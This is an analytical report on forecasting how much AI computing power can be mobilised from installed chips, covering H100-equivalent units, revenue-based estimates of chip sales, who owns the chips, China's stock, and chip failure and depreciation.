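# Forecasting how much AI computing power can be mobilised from the chips already installed

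## Installed chips and usable computing power

Computing power for artificial intelligence, or "compute", is the capacity of specialised chips to do the arithmetic behind AI models. Most of the world's stock is new. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on the industry. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

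That count is much larger than the number of chips anyone could put to a new use next month. Some of the chips are still waiting for electricity, and most of the rest are already assigned to other work, often under contract. The usable part has no settled name, so *mobilisable supply* serves here as a working term. It means the computing power that a named user could direct to a named kind of work within a stated period, at a stated price or under a stated authority.

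### Chips, clusters and data centres

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "AI chips" only for high-end, data-centre-grade chips designed for AI. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally developed for drawing images, such as those sold by Nvidia and AMD. Others include Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. AI chips are used for both training, in which a model learns from data, and inference, in which a trained model answers requests.

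A cluster is any group of chips that works as a single system. The chips can be far apart, but Sastry and colleagues note that operators usually keep them together because communicating over distance is less efficient. A data centre is the building that houses clusters and supplies their power and cooling. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts, so a million of them need about 1.4 gigawatts, and chips can easily be delivered before there is enough power to run them.

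### What the H100-equivalent measures

Chips differ so much in speed that simply counting them is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI's open database, *AI Chip Sales*, converts each type into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. An 8-bit operation uses numbers eight bits long; shorter numbers are less exact but faster to process. The H100's peak is 1,979 trillion operations per second, according to *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, a specification page from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that a Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of an H100e, and the Siyuan 590, from the Chinese designer Cambricon, as about a quarter.

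Epoch AI calls the unit "an imperfect proxy" because it is based on paper specifications. Among other things, it does not account for memory. The H200, a 2024 update of the H100, has 141 gigabytes of memory compared with the H100's 80, yet Epoch AI counts the two chips together.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, can matter more than computing speed. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* considers a model that just fits on 20 H100s, with 1.6 trillion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model) at one byte each. Producing one token, a fragment of a word, takes about 3.2 trillion operations, which the 20 chips could finish in under a tenth of a millisecond. But they must also read all 1.6 terabytes from memory, which takes 27 milliseconds at their combined 60 terabytes per second. The chips therefore run at 0.2% of peak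 speed by the essay's figures, or nearer 0.3% using the H100's specified 8-bit speed, which is lower than the speed the essay uses. Operators get round this by serving many users from each read of the model, so the same chips do far more useful work when demand is heavy.

Usable computing power also depends on the links between chips, how work is divided among them, and software. NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, carries seven times as much data on the H100 as the standard PCIe connection, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* describes an Nvidia design that runs the memory-heavy phase of inference on one set of GPUs and the arithmetic-heavy phase on another, which raises useful output without changing peak speed. Nvidia says that improvements to one of its software libraries gave up to five times better performance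 on a recent system within four months, for work that needs fast responses (IT-Online, *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings*, 2026). That is a vendor's best case, but the H100e count of those machines did not change.

Estimates of computing power can change a lot with the unit used. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposed an index for inference that adds memory and chip-to-chip communication to raw speed. It estimates how many "agentic" requests a chip could serve at once, meaning requests in which a model works through many steps and keeps a long record of what it has done. According to the technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), one GB300, a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, equals eight H200s on this index. Its lead in 8-bit speed is much smaller. Li's *AI inference capacity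 grew 4.6× in one year* applied the index to all the chips sold. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold.

The index models hardware but ignores how mature the software is. When Epoch AI tested it with the Chinese model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the modelled throughput. The eightfold ratio holds if older chips fall short by the same proportion, but it shrinks if their more mature software brings them closer to their modelled speed.

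The H100e overstates new chips for some jobs and understates them for others, so no fixed correction will work. Epoch AI's older hardware survey found that chip speed doubled every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth only every 4.1, a pattern that would make the H100e overstate new chips on memory-bound work. For agentic inference, however, it understated Blackwell. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) proposes a blended unit that weights speed at 35%, bandwidth at 25%, memory at 20%, interconnect at 15% and power at 5%, but these are starting values from industry experience and have not yet been calibrated. The H100e remains the sensible choice for adding up a world total, with any adjustment for a particular job made at the end of the calculation, once the forecaster knows what the job is.

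### The chain from delivered to suitable

Forecasters start with the *delivered stock*, which is all the AI chips that makers have sold and delivered, whether or not they are running. Epoch AI reports totals of this kind. Forecasters then narrow the stock in four steps.

The first step removes chips that owners have retired. A *survival curve* gives the share of chips of each age still in use. The second step removes chips that are not yet running, which leaves the *operational stock* of chips that are installed, powered and able to work. The time between a chip's sale and its first use in a data centre is the *deployment lag*, and chips that cannot run because they lack power or a finished building are known as *dark GPUs*. The third step keeps only chips that are idle or that their operators could move to another use or user within the period (*reallocable capacity*). The fourth step is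 to check whether those chips suit the work.

Epoch AI puts a chip's typical life at three to six years. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the think tank IFP, found that past generations stayed in use for training the most advanced models for roughly four years. A five-year-old chip may therefore still earn money on small inference jobs while adding nothing to a frontier training run.

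Written as arithmetic, the chain is a product of shares, each one a share of what the previous step left:

mobilisable supply = delivered stock × share surviving × share operational × share idle or reallocable × share suited to the work

Multiplying 20 million H100e by shares of 95%, 80%, 10% and 50% gives 0.76 million H100e, under 4% of the starting count. These inputs are placeholders, not estimates. A 10% error in the delivered stock changes the result by 10%, while an error of five percentage points in the reallocable share, here 10%, changes it by half. The shares also depend on each other. Old chips are more likely to be idle and less likely to suit demanding work, so applying the average suitability of all chips to the idle ones will probably give too high a number.

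### How the stock changes

The stock itself follows a simple rule:

stock at the end of this period = survivors from last period's stock + new deliveries

The forecaster counts chips in H100 equivalents (H100e) so that different generations can be added together. The installed stock is the chips delivered during the period plus the surviving chips from earlier periods. To count the survivors, the forecaster multiplies each past period's deliveries by the share of chips of that age still in use, then adds the results. The operational stock is calculated the same way, using chips switched on instead of chips delivered.

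When deliveries grow fast, old chips make up little of the total. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If deliveries had always grown at that rate and nobody ever retired a chip, the latest year's deliveries would make up 60% of the stock and chips more than three years old about 6%. Scrapping all of those older chips would change the total by less than the uncertainty in the sales figures, so Epoch AI can leave retirements out of its database with little loss of accuracy. If deliveries were flat and chips lasted five years, however, chips over three years old would make up two-fifths of the stock, and how long chips last would matter a great deal.

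### From chips to operations

A stock of chips does work over time, and a project needs a certain amount of work:

operations = number of chips × speed of each × seconds × utilisation

A developer with 1 million H100e for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) could perform about 3 × 10^27 operations, assuming 10^15 operations per second per H100e and 40% utilisation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that a million H100e could support dozens of training runs of GPT-4's size at once.

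The speed of 10^15 operations per second is roughly the H100's rate with 16-bit numbers, 989 trillion. At its 8-bit rate, which defines the H100e, the same 90 days yield about 6 × 10^27 operations. Either total is valid, but comparing it with a threshold stated at the other precision produces a twofold error.

Utilisation can mean the share of time a chip is busy or the share of its peak speed that does useful work. The 40% here is a share of peak over the whole 90 days, which a chip could reach by being busy 80% of the time and running at half its peak speed while busy. If a report gave the busy time for such a chip as "80% utilisation", using that figure in the formula would double the answer.

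The formula also assumes a constant number of chips. If the developer's fleet grew 2.5-fold a year, it would do about 12% more work over the 90 days than if it had stayed at its starting size.

Writers differ on which quantity to call the stock. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of competition between states, treats operations as the stock and operations per second as the flow. For forecasting supply, it is more useful to treat chips as the stock and operations as the flow, because chips carry over from one quarter to the next and idle chip time cannot be saved for later.

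### Who, for what, by when, on what terms

A forecaster can't say how much compute is available without specifying who is mobilising it, for what work, by when, and at what price or under what authority. Three cases show how much the answers differ.

Leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent it from cloud companies. If one of them wants more capacity within 90 days, the relevant supply is whatever owners will lease at the price it offers. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, and part of a second site for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone added about a quarter to Anthropic's computing power, which Epoch AI's median estimate put at 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025. The deal did not change the world's stock of chips, so a forecast of world supply would not have predicted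 it. Forecasting Anthropic's supply required guessing that a competitor would lease its chips.

In an emergency, a government could rely on legal authority where the developer relies on price. Sastry and colleagues point out that because chips are physical objects, users can be denied access to them, which is much harder with data or algorithms. Existing contracts might then matter less, but the government would still need chips in clusters of the right size, with software and staff ready for the new task. It would also have to decide which chips count as its own. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since many are open to remote customers through the cloud. A country may host a great deal of capacity that foreign firms depend on, and its own firms may run their work abroad.

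A treaty verifier is instead concerned with how quickly someone could break a limit. By the flow formula, that time equals the limit divided by chips × speed × utilisation. If a treaty capped training at 10^25 operations, 10,000 hidden H100e running at the 8-bit rate and 40% of peak would reach the cap in about 15 days, while 16 H100e would need 25 years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let clusters of up to 16 H100e go unmonitored. This bound is intended to be low enough to make it hard to spread a forbidden training run over many small sites.

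The verifier wants a cautious upper bound on the computing power someone else might have, whereas the developer wants a central estimate of what it can get. The verifier should therefore also count retired chips, dark chips and gaming cards, which the developer would ignore. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) equates 100 high-end gaming GPUs with about 33 H100s, so fewer than 50 gaming cards would reach the draft treaty's threshold. According to the same paper, a small fraction of all compute could fall within verification's margin of error. One per cent of the end-2025 delivered stock is 200,000 H100e, enough to reach the hypothetical cap in under a day.

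### How the horizon changes the answer

The only chips that can be mobilised within days are those that are already operational but idle, or that their operator can free by pausing other work. Nobody can install new chips in that time, and few contracts change hands.

More computing power can be mobilised over several months. Owners can bring stored chips into service as buildings and power connections are finished, leases expire or change hands, and companies can shift their own machines between products. New deliveries also contribute, but less than the existing stock. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows by about 25% in three months, and some of the added chips will not be running by the end of that period.

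At the same growth rate, however, chips that do not exist today would make up 84% of the stock in two years, so a forecast that far ahead depends mainly on factories, memory production and electricity. Sastry and colleagues describe the supply chain for AI chips as highly inelastic, with a few firms dominating design, chipmaking equipment and fabrication. A buyer with enough money can outbid others for next quarter's chips, but will wait much longer for the industry to make more.

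## Counting the chips delivered

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, and most chipmakers do not say how many they have sold. They do publish their revenue, which Epoch AI uses to estimate the number of chips sold. Many published world totals come from these estimates.

### From Nvidia's accounts to a chip count

Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the AI computing power sold, so the accuracy of any world total depends heavily on its Nvidia estimate. Epoch AI starts with the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter as "Compute", which covers chips and servers but not most networking equipment. This revenue was $38.9 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024, $102.3 billion in the following year and $111.0 billion in the nine months to October 2025. Epoch AI assumes that 1–5% of it comes from software and cloud services and the rest from hardware.

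Epoch AI then splits each quarter's revenue between chip types. Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown, but its executives give partial figures when they discuss results. They said the Blackwell generation brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025, about a third of data-centre revenue, and nearly 70% of Compute revenue in the next quarter.

The next step is to divide each chip's revenue by its price. Nvidia has no public price list, so Epoch AI sets a range for each chip from press reports and analysts' estimates. For the H100 and H200, the range is $27,000 to $35,000 in 2023 and $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025. Blackwell's B200 costs $33,000 to $42,000, and the B300, an upgrade with more memory, costs $38,000 to $49,000. The H20, a much weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules, costs $10,000 to $15,000. Because the prices and the revenue split are uncertain,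 Epoch AI repeats the division many times with values picked at random from the ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation). It reports the median and the range that contains 90% of the results.

The last step is to convert the chip counts to H100e. A B200 or B300 counts as about 2.5 H100e and an H20 as 0.15. For July to September 2025, Epoch AI estimated sales of 541,000 B300s, worth about $23 billion at $43,000 each. That is 1.37 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.16 to 1.61 million. Nvidia also sold about 1.5 million H20s in 2024 and 2025, but these equal only 0.22 million H100e.

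### Testing the count against Nvidia's own figures

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed sales figures that gave outsiders a rare chance to test this method. He said that, excluding China, Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) for $100 billion, and 3 million Blackwell chips, by October. The Hopper figures imply an average price of $25,000 per chip.

Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers, close to Huang's count of 4 million, but the match depends on the assumed price. The revenue split assigns about $126 billion to Hopper, which at $25,000 each would have bought 5 million chips, too many to round to 4 million. Epoch AI gets close to Huang's count only by assuming an average price nearer $30,000. Its changelog shows that in January 2026 the team fixed a bug that had made prices too high, found that the model now produced more Hoppers than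 Nvidia had disclosed, and raised its price assumptions until the total was close to what it had been before the fix. The match is therefore partly the result of tuning and is weak evidence that the method works.

Several things could explain the extra $26 billion. Huang's figures are round numbers. Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, and counts some of the money for the other parts as Compute revenue. Epoch AI also leaves out the L40, a cheaper data-centre chip, so its sales end up in the Hopper total. One analyst forecast L40 sales of only $2 to 3 billion for 2023, so the L40 can't be the main cause.

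The Blackwell figures are a better test because the model's estimate of 2.54 million (1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s) is 15% below the disclosed 3 million. Rounding does not explain the gap. Huang's slide showed 6 million because he counted the two pieces of silicon inside each Blackwell as separate GPUs. Counted that way, the model's figure would be about 5 million, and the head of a listed company is more likely to round sales down than up.

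Epoch AI may have attributed too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. Moving the roughly $9 billion attributed to the 0.3 million surplus Hoppers would add about 220,000 Blackwells, or half the shortfall. The other half would disappear if Nvidia had earned about $36,000 per Blackwell instead of the model's average of $39,000. That is plausible because the model uses the price of the version that goes into large racks for every Blackwell, and the standalone B200 and the less powerful B100 are cheaper.

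Huang's figures come to 11.6 million H100e, and Epoch AI's model gives 10.7 million. This suggests that Epoch AI undercounts Nvidia's sales outside China by about 7%, or less if many of the Blackwells missing from its count were B100s.

### Google, Amazon and Huawei

Google designs TPUs mainly for its own data centres, so its accounts show no chip sales. But its supplier Broadcom reported $12.2 billion in revenue from AI semiconductors in fiscal 2024. Broadcom has said that custom accelerators make up 65–70% of this, or $8 to 8.5 billion. Epoch AI subtracts about $1 billion that Meta spent and attributes the remaining $7 to 7.5 billion to Google.

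TPU prices are not public either. Epoch AI estimates them by adding up the cost of each TPU's logic chip, memory, packaging and assembly, then allowing for Broadcom's profit margin of about 60%. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $1,000 / (1 − 0.6) = $2,500. This method gives a price of about $12,000 for the TPUv7, with a range of $9,800 to $14,700. One semiconductor research firm put the price at $8,000, which would imply 50% more chips for the same revenue.

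The mix of TPU versions matters even more. In January 2026 Epoch AI concluded that Google had switched to newer versions faster than Epoch had assumed. This correction, together with lower estimates of Broadcom's margin, raised Epoch's estimate of the number of TPUs by 5% and of their total computing power by 36%.

Newer data allow a rough check on the method. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100e, double the previous quarter's total. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* gives Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue for its fiscal third quarter as $16.7 billion. If two-thirds of that came from custom accelerators, and Google accounted for 78% of those, as the bank HSBC forecast for 2026, the price would be about $11,000 per TPU. This is within Epoch AI's range for the TPUv7,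 although the shipment and revenue figures may not cover exactly the same months.

The best evidence for Amazon is the company's statement in February 2026 that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". Epoch AI had previously estimated 2.5 million from the size of Amazon's data centres, and wrote in the notes to its January data that it was "relatively confident" the total was above 2 million. In March it cut its estimate to 1.4 million.

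Estimates of Huawei's chip sales come from outside analysts, who disagree. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected about 150,000 of the Ascend 910B and 650,000 of the newer 910C, while the brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department put the total at 200,000, which may cover only chips made entirely in China. Epoch AI settled on 200,000 of the 910B and 600,000 of the 910C, or 530,000 H100e in total. Its figures are closer to SemiAnalysis's, mainly because SemiAnalysis gives more detail.

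Epoch AI estimates AMD's chip sales with a revenue model like the one it uses for Nvidia. For Cambricon, it uses the company's annual report, which discloses the number of units sold. It leaves out chips designed by Meta, Microsoft, Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras, which together probably amount to less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

### The total and how fast it grows

Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates from January 2026, with the later Trainium2 correction, gives the following split.

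| Chip family | Million H100e sold | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell (B200, B300) | 6.4 | 37% |
| Nvidia Hopper (H100, H200) | 4.3 | 25% |
| Google TPU, all versions | 3.1 | 18% |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 1.1 | 7% |
| AMD | 1.0 | 6% |
| Huawei Ascend | 0.7 | 4% |
| Nvidia models for China (A800, H800, H20) | 0.4 | 2% |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.3 | 2% |
| Total | 17.3 | 100% |

The table covers Nvidia and Google sales only to about the end of October 2025, and AMD sales to September. Sales in the last weeks of the year account for most of the difference between the table's total and the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI now gives for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's first release of the data, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, gave a figure of just over 15 million. The stock about tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Blackwell's share of it had risen to 50% by mid-2026,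 according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*.

The latest stock estimate these figures support is about 32 million H100e at mid-2026. The quarterly estimates add up to about 12 million at mid-2025, and Li's study found that the stock grew 2.6-fold over the following year.

In Epoch AI's January 2026 data, quarterly sales of computing power had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts growth since 2024 at 2.5-fold. The first figure is higher because it includes 2023, when the rush to buy H100s pushed growth to about sixfold. Over two years, the higher rate would give a result 1.7 times as large as the lower one. The lower rate is the better guide because that rush is over. Epoch AI also sees signs that growth is still slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect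 a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no revenue from its next generation, Rubin, by July 2026.

With growth this fast, a wrong date can matter more than a wrong price. In August 2026, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues wrote in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that data centres held about 20 million AI chips "today" and would hold about 200 million by the end of 2028, with the number doubling roughly every nine months. The 20 million was the total at the end of 2025, measured in H100e rather than physical chips. Doubling every nine months from August 2026 gives a little under 200 million by the end of 2028, but starting from December 2025 gives 320 million.

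### Who owns the chips

Sales totals do not show who bought the chips. Nvidia says that its largest cloud customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, which through 2024 gave Microsoft about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Meta 11%, and Amazon and Google 8% each. It then compares the result with each company's capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's spending even though AI was probably driving that spending up, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. It assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainiums to Amazon.

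Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the stock at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs made up almost 4 million of that, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

The remaining 29% is much harder to trace. Besides Chinese buyers and xAI, it includes smaller AI cloud companies, known as neoclouds, and government-backed projects, which accounted for around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. It also includes laboratories and companies that buy their own chips. Epoch AI has no full breakdown, but it notes that the largest neocloud, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity, which probably makes it a bigger owner than xAI.

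The rule that every TPU belongs to Google is also becoming outdated. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Anthropic had ordered $10 billion of TPUs through Broadcom, and Epoch AI plans to revise its method for 2026.

### China's stock

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100e. Each of the four largest US owners had more. Huawei's chips made up most of the Chinese stock, and the rest was mainly Nvidia chips that US rules allowed at the time of sale.

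The 5% excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the researchers Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 A100s and H100s reached China illegally in 2024. In customs records for 2024–25, China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If smuggled servers account for the difference and cost $35,000 per chip, they contain about 90,000 H100s, or fewer if the price was higher.

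The estimate also leaves out chips abroad that Chinese companies rent. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, added smuggled and rented chips to the legal ones and reached about 2.8 million H100e in spring 2026. A separate ChinaTalk analysis started from demand and calculated that China's AI services would need 558,000 H100e. It assumed that only 20% of the chips China can use are working at any one time, which also gives about 2.8 million.

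The agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems, because the second author considered anything from 10% to 30% reasonable for the share of chips in use, which gives totals from 1.9 to 5.6 million. A forecaster estimating how many chips Beijing could physically seize should start near 1 million and add an allowance for smuggling. The higher figure suits forecasts of what Chinese developers can use, but much of it depends on foreign owners continuing to rent to them.

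### Other ways to count

A second way to count chips is by their components. Every leading AI chip needs advanced silicon, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and capacity on a packaging line that joins the two, such as the CoWoS process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Epoch AI has estimated Nvidia's, AMD's, Google's and Amazon's use of each in every quarter of 2024 and 2025. Few companies supply these, so their output limits what all chip designers can sell, including designers that publish no figures. However, the method depends on estimates of how much output is defective and who gets the rest. Chips also leave the packaging line well before delivery.

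For Trainium2, an estimate from packaging data would have been more accurate than Epoch AI's first estimate. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used packaging orders to forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. Adding about 300,000 from 2024 gives the 1.4 million that Amazon later disclosed.

Chip numbers can also be estimated from data-centre power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts OpenAI's power capacity into chips. It assumes that the capacity added each year contains Nvidia chips in the proportions Nvidia sold them, and uses the power each chip needs, including its share of the server. This method suits companies that rent their chips, because chipmakers' accounts do not record them as buyers. The estimate depends heavily on the chip mix. One gigawatt of chip power supports about 1.4 million H100e if all the chips are H100s and 2.1 million if they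 are B200s.

Published power figures are not always independent of chip counts. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* cites Stanford's AI Index 2026, which put the power use of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025, including 11.8 gigawatts for the chips. The chips in Epoch AI's January 2026 data also have a combined rated power of 11.8 gigawatts, and the 29.6 gigawatt total is about 2.5 times that. Stanford's figure is therefore almost certainly the chip count converted into watts, so it cannot confirm the count. It also includes the 1.1 million Trainium2s that Epoch AI later removed.

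Satellite images and building permits show data centres directly and are the best of these sources for telling which chips are running. Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, counted 5.2 million operational H100e at tracked sites on 31 March 2026, or 26% of a world total of 20.2 million. That total is close to the figure for the end of 2025. If Cottier used the end-2025 figure unchanged, the tracked sites held nearer a fifth of the world's stock, which had grown by March. By September the database of tracked sites covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

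The difficulty is extrapolating to the chips that satellites miss. Epoch AI estimated that two Amazon sites held about 1 million Trainium2s at the end of 2025. A model built on this estimate gave a total of 1.9 million, on the assumption that the two sites held a little over half of all Trainium2s. Amazon's disclosure implies that they held nearly three-quarters.

Lists of known clusters cover even less. Epoch AI estimates that its own list, which has more than 500 entries, covers 10–20% of the world's computing power. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 460,904 installed Hopper GPUs, about a ninth of the 4 million that Nvidia says it sold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* also warns of gaps in its data on China. These lists are still useful for forecasting mobilisation because they give the owner, location and size of individual machines, which revenue models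 cannot. A forecaster can take the world total from revenue and use the lists to judge how many chips are in clusters large enough for a particular job.

Adding up such a list can give a badly wrong total. Voronoi, a data graphics site, used Epoch AI data to report that ten countries operate 496 clusters with the combined computing power of 79 million H100s. That is about four times all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 and more than twice the estimate for mid-2026. Counting planned clusters along with existing ones would produce an error like this.

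### Where the count goes wrong

Chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a server builder, and the final buyer may receive the chips weeks later, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. A stock that grows 2.5-fold a year grows about 8% a month, so if chips spend a month with server builders, final buyers hold about 7% less than the recorded total. Nvidia's unsold chips do not affect the count, because Nvidia has not yet recorded revenue for them.

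Confusing server prices with chip prices causes larger errors. An H100 server costs about $35,000 per GPU, whereas the GPU alone sold for about $25,000. Dividing Huang's $100 billion by the server price gives 2.9 million Hoppers, over a million too few. For Blackwell, SemiAnalysis puts a full rack of 72 GPUs at $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, but part of that counts as networking revenue or goes to other suppliers.

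A forecaster who adds up companies' own claims can count rented chips more than once. Colossus 1 belongs to xAI, but Anthropic can fairly describe the same 300,000 H100e as its computing power. Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and rents them out again, so three companies may claim one chip. Nvidia rents back some of the chips it has sold and uses them for its own cloud service. Epoch AI avoids double counting by assigning each chip only to its owner. ChinaTalk's total does not follow that rule, so adding it to the American companies' totals would count some chips twice.

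Peak ratings overstate what some chips can do. The TPUv7 is rated at 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second, close to Blackwell's rating of about 5,000 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). At mid-2026, Blackwell made up 50% of peak capacity but 73% of the capacity for agentic inference on Li's index. The TPUv7 supplied another 14% of that inference capacity. All other chips together supplied only 13%, although they probably made up about two-fifths of peak capacity. Epoch AI considers H100e figures most accurate for training, which depends less on memory speed.

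Ratings for Chinese chips are even less certain. Huawei has not published an 8-bit speed for the 910C, so Epoch AI assumes it is twice the 16-bit speed. Cambricon's Siyuan 590 counts as 0.26 H100e by its reported 8-bit speed but 0.35 by its 16-bit speed, which is about a third more.

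## Allowing for worn-out and retired chips

Cumulative sales overstate the number of chips in use because some chips break and owners retire others. A claim such as "GPUs last six years" could refer to physical failure, economic retirement or accounting depreciation, and a forecaster has to distinguish between them. Physical failure means that a chip breaks and nobody can repair it. Economic retirement means that an owner takes a working chip out of service because it costs more to run than it earns, or because something better could use its place. Accounting depreciation spreads the purchase price over an assumed useful life, and a chip can run for years after its book value reaches zero.

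### How often chips fail

Few operators publish how many chips they replace. One of the best records comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delta's staff replaced 4 of 448 A100s in 895 days and 2 of 608 H100s in 146 days. Those are rates of about 0.4% and 0.8% a year, but the H100 rate is based on only two replacements, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.1% to 3% a year.

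Delta's GPUs also ran under mild conditions, liquid-cooled to about 40°C and busy only 40–50% of the time. The figures start after a testing phase in which errors were about ten times as frequent and staff replaced faulty hardware. This fits the "bathtub" pattern, in which failures are common at first, then rare for a long period, then more common as parts wear out, a stage Delta's chips had not yet reached.

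*GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analysed over 100,000 GPU-years from the 18,688 GPUs in Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and found that reliability depended heavily on cooling. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reads the study's charts for the bottom section of each cabinet, where cold air entered, as showing more than 95% of GPUs still working at three years. At six years the figure was above 90% in the coolest positions and just over 60% in the warmest. Titan's operators had to rework the GPU hardware three times, so newer machines may do better.

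Some reported failure rates are much higher. Meta's training run for Llama 3 suffered 148 stoppages from faulty GPUs and 72 from faulty memory in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. TrendForce relayed a report that converted these stoppages into an annual failure rate of 9%, or 27% over three years. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, points out that Meta was counting interruptions, and that a restart clears most GPU memory errors. Delta's A100s logged 14,821 serious errors but needed only four replacements. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a hardware failure rate of 2–5% a month in IBM's AI clusters. If each failure had destroyed a chip, IBM would have lost between a fifth and almost half of its fleet each year. Most such failures take machines out of service temporarily, so they belong with idle capacity.

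Epoch AI has estimated how much failures reduce the total, using Nvidia chips only. It assumes that lifespans follow a normal distribution with a mean of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. The mean is a compromise between Titan, where the average time between failures was 2.9 years per GPU, and the Llama 3 run, where it was about nine. Both figures include non-fatal failures, so Epoch AI treats them as lower bounds on lifespan.

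On these assumptions, Nvidia's installed chips came to about 4 million H100e at the end of 2024. By then the two older generations had shrunk from their peaks by less than 3% of that total. With a mean lifetime of three or nine years instead of five, the stock still grew 2.3-fold a year. A three-year mean lowered the total by up to a quarter, but Epoch AI rounds its results too coarsely to give an exact figure.

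Epoch AI's model of hardware failure removes a quarter of chips by age four and three-quarters by age six, far more than measured failure rates imply. It makes more sense as a guess at failure and retirement combined.

### The depreciation dispute

SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) gives the depreciation period as six years at Amazon's cloud business (AWS), Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave, five at the smaller cloud company Lambda and four at Nebius, another cloud company. According to Feeley's *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (2026), Meta lengthened the period for most of its servers to 5.5 years in January 2025, which cut that year's depreciation by $2.92 billion. Amazon shortened its period instead. The choice changes reported profits but not the hardware. A $40,000 chip adds $10,000 a year to expenses if it is depreciated over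 four years, and $5,000 a year if it is depreciated over eight.

Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, thinks the depreciation periods are too long. He estimated that the big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips?*, reported a reply from the research firm Alpine Macro, which argued that software updates had made the A100 two to three times faster than at launch, and that inference can often use older chips in larger numbers. It added that Google was still running seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation. SiliconANGLE similarly describes a GPU spending two years training frontier models, two on real-time inference and two on batch jobs that can wait, but it expects the large clouds to shorten their depreciation schedules to five years. It discloses that many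 of the companies it covers are its sponsors.

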